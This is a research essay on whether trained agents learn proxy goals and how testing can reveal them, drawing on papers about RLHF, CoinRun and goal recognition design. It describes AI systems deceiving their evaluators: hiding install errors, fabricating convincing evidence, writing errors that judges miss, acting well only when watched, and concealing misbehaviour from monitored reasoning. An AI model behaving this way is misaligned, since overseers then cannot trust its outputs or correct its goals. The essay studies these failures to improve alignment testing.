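### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote, Dragan and colleagues, 2024) gives a general analysis of what training rewards when the person judging the agent sees only part of what happens. It assumes that she has sensible preferences about what actually happens, forms a belief about the parts she can't see, and judges each attempt by how good she expects it to have been. Training on her judgements then produces a policy that maximises how good its behaviour looks to her, which may differ from how good it is.

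Two measures describe the gap. The overestimation error is how much better an attempt looks than it is, and the underestimation error is how much better it is than it looks. Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with one that is truly best:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the person overestimates it more on average and it looks better to her than the truly best policy does.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if the person underestimates it less on average but its true performance is worse.

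They prove that if what the person sees is fully determined by what happens, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best but doesn't look best.

Their examples involve an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log, and the assistant can run commands in a way that hides error messages. If a package is missing from the log, the person thinks the assistant either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. With invented numbers, she might value a reported failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0. If she thinks the two explanations of an empty log are equally likely, a hidden failure looks like −3 to her. Hiding the error therefore looks better than reporting it, although she would consider it worse if she knew. With these numbers, the assistant will stop hiding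 errors only if she thinks the probability that an empty log means a hidden failure is above 5/6.

In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on a detailed log, which the person finds tedious. Suppose she values a quiet success at 5, a success with a long log at 4 and no attempt at 0. If she thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, she will rate a quiet success at 2.5. The assistant will learn to produce the long log, which she rates at 4, and she will end up well informed but slightly worse off than with a quiet success.

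A legible reach can have the same drawback when the person already knows the robot's goal. Whether the reach's detour is overjustification depends on whether the true reward includes the value of being understood.

Lang and colleagues tested whether a training program could allow for what the person cannot see. They used four versions of the examples, with a simulated person whose beliefs the program knew exactly. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of them. The corrected method found it in three, though they put one of those successes down to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the program can learn from the person's choices only the average value she places on the two cases. A reward function that placed enormous value on success when an error would have been hidden, and correspondingly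 little on ordinary success, would fit her choices perfectly. Training can therefore leave more than one possible goal even with a perfect model of the observer.

The theory is about people who compare attempts. It applies to legibility rewards only by analogy, but the analogy is close because a legibility reward also depends only on what the observer comes to believe.

### More convincing, but not more correct

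Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training models on people's preferences. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. To compare outputs from before and after RLHF, the researchers gave 35 people with experience of close reading three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

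After training, people approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. To see whether errors had become harder to spot, the researchers looked at problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
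| Questions, reward learned from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test the judges wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original code and found that it had cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The network that supplied the reward received the question, the answers and the argument, but never the passage. When they gave the full passage to both this network and the one being trained, and also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised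 accuracy from 49% to 72%. They redid only one of the three experiments, the one with general preferences, and did not repeat the study with human judges. Many of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also been cut off.

This greatly weakens Wen and colleagues' results as evidence about ordinary training. In the question task, the model usually could not know the right answer and the source of its reward could not check it, so sounding right was almost the only way to earn more reward. This is an extreme case of an observer who sees only part of the scene. Even then, the outcome was not inevitable. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but again withheld most of the text, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, but doubt that this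 experiment shows how strong those incentives usually are.

Researchers have also found that training a language model to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its written reasoning can remove the signs without removing all of the misbehaviour.

### Training against an agent that cheats

Legibility training has a more encouraging record where designers can check the result. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a "prover" language model to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a smaller "verifier" model could check. They cite robotics research on showing intent, but they call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, whatever process produced it.

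In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They trained the next verifier on both kinds of solution. They aimed for a helpful prover whose correct solutions the verifier would accept, and a verifier that would reject false solutions from any prover of the same type.

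The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. People judging the solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, so the training also taught a model to write errors that people miss. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions were hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy that comes with legible solutions a *legibility tax*, comparable to the longer path of a legible reach.

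The method differs from a plain legibility reward in two ways. First, the verifier trains against an opponent that tries to mislead it, so it cannot accept a solution just because it looks convincing. Swinging the wrong way is easy for a robot, and if it does so half the time, its swing is worthless as evidence of its goal. Making a false solution look right is harder, and training the verifier makes it harder still. Second, in the helpful role, any correct solution earns more reward than any incorrect one, and being convincing only decides between solutions that are equally correct.

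That rule requires known correct answers, which the researchers had for every training problem. They leave tasks without known answers to future work. The equivalent for CoinRun would be a program that can always detect whether the agent took the coin, and such a program would already have caught the agent behind the wall. Prover-verifier training can make a correct result easier for people to recognise, but it doesn't show what goal produced the result. Kirchner and colleagues explicitly distinguish between the two.

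### Does the credit belong to the reward or to the levels?

Advocates of legibility training can reasonably reply to the first CoinRun case that a legibility reward labelled "coin" does nothing when the coin is always at the end of the level. Anyone who wanted the reward to work would have to build levels where the coin is elsewhere, and training on those levels might correct the agent's goal. Listing candidate goals also makes designers consider what else the agent could be pursuing, which they might otherwise not do until something went wrong.

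The evidence supports the part about levels. A small share of varied levels was enough in CoinRun, though the maze agents needed more. Armstrong and colleagues' method also supports it. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and received no reward. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two guesses about whether the reward had been for getting to the end or getting the coin. It could then show a person an image typical of each guess, and the person picked the coin. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both guesses, without asking anyone, got it in 65.42%.

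The person's choice was useful only because the two guesses produced different images on the new levels. On the original levels, both images would have shown the character beside a coin at the right-hand wall. The method's wider value is uncertain because it is proprietary, its developers ran the test themselves, and they tried it only on CoinRun. But an agent that shows what it takes its goal to be, and lets a person correct it, is closer to what people hope for from legibility than an agent that earns a reward for looking right.

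None of these studies tested a legibility reward. A direct test would train some CoinRun agents with the ordinary reward and others with a legibility reward added, then move the coin. It would also have to vary the share of training levels with moved coins, and whether the end of the level is on the observer's list. If the analysis above is right, the legibility reward should make no consistent difference when the coin is always at the end during training. If a few training levels have moved coins, it might speed up the correction or add nothing to the effect of the ordinary reward.

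Researchers have observed agents learning proxy goals, varied training correcting those goals, and a policy earning approval for a grasp it had not made. The claim that a legibility reward would make a proxy-seeking agent appear to have the intended goal is so far only an inference from how the reward works.

### Is there another goal to reveal?

Another reply is that there may be no separate goal to reveal. Suppose that after legibility training the agent collects the coin in every level, wherever the coin is and whoever is watching. It seems odd to say that its real goal is still to reach the right-hand wall. On this view, a goal is a summary of what an agent does across situations, so changing the behaviour everywhere changes the goal.

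Langosco and colleagues give a definition of this kind. An agent's *behavioural objective* is the reward it appears to optimise. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a path. In the first, the system is an agent pursuing some goal, and paths that serve that goal better are exponentially more probable. In the second, it is a device that follows a fixed rule. If the first explanation fits better, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible goal, much as it does in the observer models for robots.

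Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid world where any square could be the goal. One policy found the goal wherever it was, and another still went to the goal's old location after it had moved. The method gave each a probability of 0.9999 of pursuing a goal. It gave a probability of 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to say in advance which goals are plausible.

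The behavioural view is right about an agent that behaves as intended in every situation. Designers see only a sample of situations, though, and legibility training adds situations in which an observer is watching. The agent that waits behind the wall behaves as intended whenever the observer can see it, but not behind the wall, so even on the behavioural view its goal isn't the coin.

Parts of one system can also fit different goals. The CoinRun agents had an *actor* that chose the movements and a *critic* that estimated during training how much reward was to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When they made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, whereas an actor that matched the critic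 would have stopped there. The actor's behaviour fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", while the intended goal was the coin.

Only the actor matters for predicting what the finished agent will do. But if training continued, the critic's estimates would affect how the actor changed, so someone who knew only the agent's behaviour would be missing information about it, though not necessarily a single hidden goal.

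Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect nearly all of them before opening the last chest. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it already had. A goal of collecting keys predicts most of this behaviour, but it would be hard to name a goal that predicts all of it.

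The two views agree wherever two descriptions of an agent predict different behaviour. If "coin" and "right-hand end" predict different behaviour in some level, what the agent would do there is a fact about it, even before anyone has built that level. The choice between the descriptions has no practical consequences if they predict the same behaviour in every level the agent will ever meet.

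## How can behaviour be tested so that it reveals the goal?

If two descriptions of an agent's goal predict different behaviour in some situation, designers can put the agent in that situation and watch what it does. The result is strong evidence about the learned goal if three conditions hold:

1. The designers' list of candidate goals includes the plausible proxies.
2. The goals on the list call for different actions in the test.
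3. The designers have not trained the agent on the judgement they use to mark the test.

A CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end fails the second condition. Designers who move the coin but haven't considered the proxy may see the agent run past it and blame clumsiness. And if they rewarded the agent in training for behaviour they judged to be coin-seeking, their approval in the test may only show that it has learned what they approve of.

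### What three good results are worth

Suppose the designers initially think the agent is equally likely to be pursuing the coin, as they intended, or the end of the level. They build levels in which an agent running right usually misses the coin. An agent pursuing the coin collects it in 95% of these levels and dies on the way in the rest. An agent pursuing the end of the level collects the coin by accident in 20%. Each success has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 in favour of the coin as the goal. Three successes multiply the odds by about 107, which raises the probability that the agent is pursuing the coin from 50% to 99%.

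Suppose the designers had also used such levels in training, and that an agent which still has the proxy goal passes 90% of them. The ratio falls to 1.06, and three successes give the intended goal a probability of only 54%. Reaching 99% would take 85 successes in a row, which even an agent with the intended goal would manage only about once in 80 attempts.

| Test | Intended agent passes | Proxy agent passes | Ratio per success | Probability of the intended goal after three successes |
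|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 99% |
| Coin in a random place | 95% | 59% | 1.61 | 81% |
| Also used in training | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent got the coin 59% of the time when they moved it at random. Moving the coin at random is therefore a much weaker test than putting it where an agent that runs to the right would miss it.

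A failure can be stronger evidence than a success. In the test kept out of training, an agent with the intended goal fails 5% of the time and a proxy agent 80%, so a failure is 16 times as likely from a proxy agent. After three successes, one failure brings the probability of the intended goal back down to 87%. How the agent fails also matters, because running skilfully past the coin is much stronger evidence of a proxy than dying halfway to it. Designers lose this information if they record only passes and failures.

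Multiplying the ratios assumes that the tests are independent. If the three levels are nearly identical, an agent that passes one will probably pass them all, so three successes provide little more evidence than one success, which gives 83%. Designers also rarely know the pass rates. They could estimate them by training some agents with a reward for the coin in widely varied levels and others with a reward for reaching the end, then running both kinds on the test levels.

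Training on the test levels may have corrected the agent's goal. If the designers have good reason to think that such training corrects nine agents in ten, they start out 90% confident that the goal was corrected, and three successes raise that to 91%. They can be fairly confident, but almost entirely because of what they know about the training.

### Places where goals show early

*Goal recognition design* is the study of how to change an environment so that an agent in it shows its goal sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, give the example of an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, for domestic and international flights. Passengers can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn left or right, and until they turn, they are on a shortest path to either gate. *Worst case distinctiveness* is the largest number of steps an efficient agent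 can take while its path still fits more than one goal, which is 4 in this hall. A barrier in front of the entrance makes everyone turn immediately, which reduces the measure to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

The straight CoinRun level from the previous section is 10 units long. If each step covers one unit, the measure is 10 with the coin at the end and 5 with the coin halfway along. If the designers start the agent in the middle and put the coin to its left, the measure is 0, because the first step shows which of the two goals the agent is pursuing.

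To calculate the measure, Keren and colleagues give an ordinary planning program a problem with two imaginary agents, one for each goal, that start together. Each step they take together counts as slightly less than a full step, so the joint plan with the lowest total keeps them together for as long as possible. The measure is the number of steps they take before they part. The reduction must be too small to make a detour worthwhile. In the airport, where the nearer gate is six steps away, it must be less than a sixth of a step.

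Another program then looks for actions to forbid. On one grid problem, forbidding a single move reduced the measure from 4 to 0. Across four sets of planning problems, the better of two search methods found an improvement in 9% to 47% of cases, and it never made any goal harder to reach.

These results assume that agents act optimally, that actions have certain outcomes, and that the observer sees everything. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, relax the first and last assumptions. If passengers may waste up to two steps, the airport's measure rises to 6, the single barrier no longer helps, and three barriers are needed to bring the measure down to 0. Across a set of problems about campus activities, the average measure rose from 1.2 for optimal agents to 5.3 for agents allowed three extra steps. When the observer can't see some actions,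 adding a sensor may help more than adding a barrier. For example, for the agent that went behind a wall to wait instead of taking the coin, the designers need a camera behind the wall.

With up to four changes allowed and everything visible, Keren and colleagues could reduce the measure in 82% of the grid navigation problems but in none of the network intrusion or space station problems.

Trained agents, like people, are seldom optimal. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, recorded 200 people finding their way through small grids. The assumption that people take the shortest path predicted 71% of the moves in the test data, and a neural network trained on the other recordings predicted 84%. The researchers then used the network to redesign 30 grids, with up to 20 changes each, and tested them with another 200 people against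 the originals and grids redesigned in other ways. In the grids based on the network, people with different goals had the fewest moves in common, and a program that inferred goals from the first part of a path did best. That program used the same network to estimate how likely each move was, which may have favoured these grids, but the count of shared moves doesn't depend on the network.

This suggests designers should predict a proxy agent's moves from how such agents actually behave, for example using the comparison agents. Kasumba and colleagues assume that behaviour stays the same over time, so the predictions could become outdated for an agent still in training.

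The main advantage of goal recognition design over a legibility reward is that designers can apply it to a trained agent without changing the agent. The agent gets no reward for appearing to pursue the coin, and it reveals its goal if it runs efficiently towards the wall.

### Redesign that hides differences

Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, change environments for another purpose, to make it easier for a robot to behave as people expect. In their example, a robot carries food from a restaurant's kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to drive between two tables, but it cannot fit and goes round them. Once the designers put up two barriers, customers can see that the gap is closed, so the longer route looks sensible.

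The program searches for the set of changes with the lowest weighted sum of three quantities: how far the robot's most explicable plan is from what people expect, the cost of the changes, and the cost of the plan to the robot. It counts the cost of the changes only once, even though the robot repeats its task. People become less surprised with repetition, so the program counts each repetition 0.9 times as much as the one before, and ten trips count as much as about 6.5 first trips. In the restaurant, the program added no barriers for a single trip and two for ten trips.

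In simulated tests on three sets of planning problems, the distance between the robot's plans and people's expectations fell by 85% for stacking blocks, 59% for moving on a grid and between 29% and 39% for deliveries by truck. Plan cost rose by about 10% for the blocks and between 8% and 15% for the deliveries. It didn't rise on the grid, where the program changed the person's model of the robot by removing diagonal moves that the person had thought it could make. In practice, this would mean telling the person. The method assumes the person's model is known and doesn't address how to find it out.

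Such an environment could be worse than useless as a test of a trained agent's goal. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that a robot confined to a cage is completely but trivially explicable. An agent with any goal would stay in the cage, so watching it there gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence about its goal. Barriers add evidence when they lead agents with different goals to take different routes, and remove it when they leave only one sensible route. Designers who want to detect an agent pursuing a proxy goal should leave open a route that only such an agent would take, and make that route easy.

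### Showing people what the robot is after

Designers may also want a person, such as a future user, to learn the agent's objective from a few examples. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives* (2017), Huang and colleagues had a simulated self-driving car choose which examples of its own driving to show. The program models how a person infers an objective from behaviour, much as in inverse planning, and picks the examples that should bring that person's guess closest to the car's objective. Some versions of the model that allowed for people's inexact inferences produced examples that better helped people anticipate the car's behaviour in new situations.

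In CoinRun, a good example would show the agent turning back for a coin it could have left, while a level with the coin at the end would be useless. But the method can only teach an objective that someone has written down.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), also by Huang and colleagues, shows people the *critical states* of a trained policy, where the choice of action matters greatly according to the policy's own estimates. In their user studies, people who saw these states made better-informed decisions about whether to use a policy and when to take over from it.

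If an agent has learned a proxy goal, its critical states depend on that proxy. The CoinRun critic's value estimates hardly changed with the presence of a coin, so clips selected using them would probably show the agent jumping over monsters and pits, and doing it well. A viewer could be impressed by these clips, and to see that the agent had the wrong goal, she would have to notice that none of them showed a choice about a coin.

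### A driver's test

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes machine teaching, which is choosing examples for a learner, from machine testing, which is choosing questions to find out what an agent has already learned. It aims for a "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. The robot is aligned with that person if its policy is optimal under her reward function, or approximately aligned if it falls short of the optimum by no more than a set amount from any starting state. The test should be as short as possible while keeping low both the share of misaligned robots that pass and the share of aligned robots that fail. In the CoinRun example, requiring three successes would pass 0.8% of proxy agents and fail 14% of agents with the intended goal.

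Their main theorem covers a rational robot, meaning one that always chooses an action that is best under some reward function. The function must be a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. She can then establish exact alignment with a short test if she can ask the robot for its weights, for the reward or value it assigns to particular situations, or for its preference between two paths.

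A small example shows how a few questions can cover many situations. Suppose the reward for a path is

a × (1 if the agent gets the coin, otherwise 0) + b × (units of progress to the right)

The person's own a is positive and her b is 0. She asks the robot two questions about a level 10 units long:

- Would it rather get a coin at the start and stay there, or run to the end without one? Choosing the coin means that a > 10b.
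- Would it rather get a coin at the far end, or stay at the start without one? Choosing the coin means that a + 10b > 0.

Together, the two answers show that a is more than ten times the size of b, whether b is positive or negative. The robot will therefore prefer getting the coin to missing it in any level up to 10 units long, wherever the coin is. These two questions were the hardest, so a robot that passes them would pass all the others.

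This guarantee depends on the assumptions. If the reward has a third feature, such as the coin's colour, a robot that cares only about yellow objects will answer both questions correctly as long as the coins are yellow. The assumption of rationality also matters because it lets the person predict the robot's behaviour elsewhere from its answers, but by itself it rules out no behaviour. Brown and colleagues note that a robot whose reward is zero everywhere is rational whatever it does. In the example, such a robot could choose the coin twice by chance, so the person has to ask whether it has a definite preference.

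A CoinRun agent can't answer questions about paths; it can only act. Brown and colleagues show that a tester who may only ask what a robot would do in each situation cannot verify exact alignment. They also show that if the tester can carefully construct the test environments, then under certain conditions observing the policy in only two of them is enough to verify alignment across an infinite set of environments.

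Trained agents are unlikely to be rational enough for this. A reward function inferred from two levels would probably not have predicted the agent that chased pictures of keys, or the one that ran on through the wall its critic valued most. Language models can at least answer questions about their preferences, but those answers are also trained behaviour, so the person asking would need a reason to believe them.

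### Evidence that training has not touched

The difference between 99% and 54% in the CoinRun example came entirely from training on the test. Designers can avoid this loss by reserving some source of evidence that never affects the reward, such as a kind of level used only for testing, a camera angle, or a signal from inside the agent, like the critic's estimates. Training fitted those estimates to the reward that followed and did not reward the critic for appearing to value coins, so researchers could take it seriously when the estimates did not respond to the coin.

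The levels that best reveal whether an agent has learned a proxy are also the best ones for training it out. If designers keep all of these levels for testing, they will have a good test, but the agent is more likely to learn the proxy. They could instead train on one kind of variation, such as coins moved along the ground, and test on another, such as coins behind the starting point. Passing the test would then show that the correction extends beyond the training levels.

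The reasoning a language model writes before its answer may reveal its goal. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that its automated graders do not see this reasoning during reinforcement learning. The model therefore earns no reward for reasoning that merely looks good, so training is less likely to remove signs of a wrong goal. But rewarding answers may still change the reasoning, because the same network writes both, and the written reasoning is not guaranteed to be what produced the answer. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the practice.

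Designers can select agents for passing a reserved test without ever adding the test to the reward. Suppose a training set-up produces only proxy agents, and each has a 0.8% chance of passing all three CoinRun tests. If the designers discard every agent that fails and train another, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the first hundred will pass. That agent has the same proxy goal as the ones they discarded. The designers can avoid mistaking it for an agent with the intended goal if they count the failed runs as evidence about the set-up. The problem gets worse if they adjust the training after each failure until an agent passes.

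### Goals and situations nobody tested

A test can't distinguish the intended goal from another that produces the same behaviour in that test. Suppose the designers think there is a 45% chance that the agent is pursuing the coin, as intended, a 45% chance that it is pursuing the end of the level, and a 10% chance that it has some goal they haven't thought of. Suppose also that this unknown goal happens to pass the tests as often as the intended one. After three successes, the probability is below 1% for the end of the level, 81% for the coin and 18% for the unknown goal. More successes of the same kind would leave the odds between the coin and the unknown goal at 4.5 to 1. Varying the tests widely gives more chances to detect an unknown goal, but nobody can say how much variety is enough without some idea of what the goal might be.

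More varied tests also put the agent in situations less like its training. An agent that has always started at the left may act incompetently when it starts in the middle, and the designers then learn about its skills but little about its goal. For situations they have not tested, they depend on assumptions, like those in the driver's test, about how the agent's choices in one situation relate to its choices in another.

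The agent may also behave differently when someone is testing it, even if it has no plan to deceive. If the designers judged the agent only when a certain camera was in view, training may have taught it to get the coin whenever that camera is there. Suppose a proxy agent detects such a cue in half of the tests and always passes those, but passes only 20% of the others, as before. Its overall pass rate is then 60%, and after three successes the probability that an agent has the intended goal is 80% instead of 99%.

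Keren and colleagues distinguish between observed agents that take no notice of the observer, those that try to hide their goals, and those that try to show them. Their methods, like the driver's test, assume that the observer doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. However, their allowance for wasted steps is also useful against an agent that is hiding something. In the level where the agent starts in the middle with the coin to its left, an agent willing to waste at most four steps can keep its goal unclear for at most four steps, so the designers only have to watch for longer than that. But they have to guess how much the agent would give up to look right, and an agent that took the coin whenever it was watched would pass every test they could observe.
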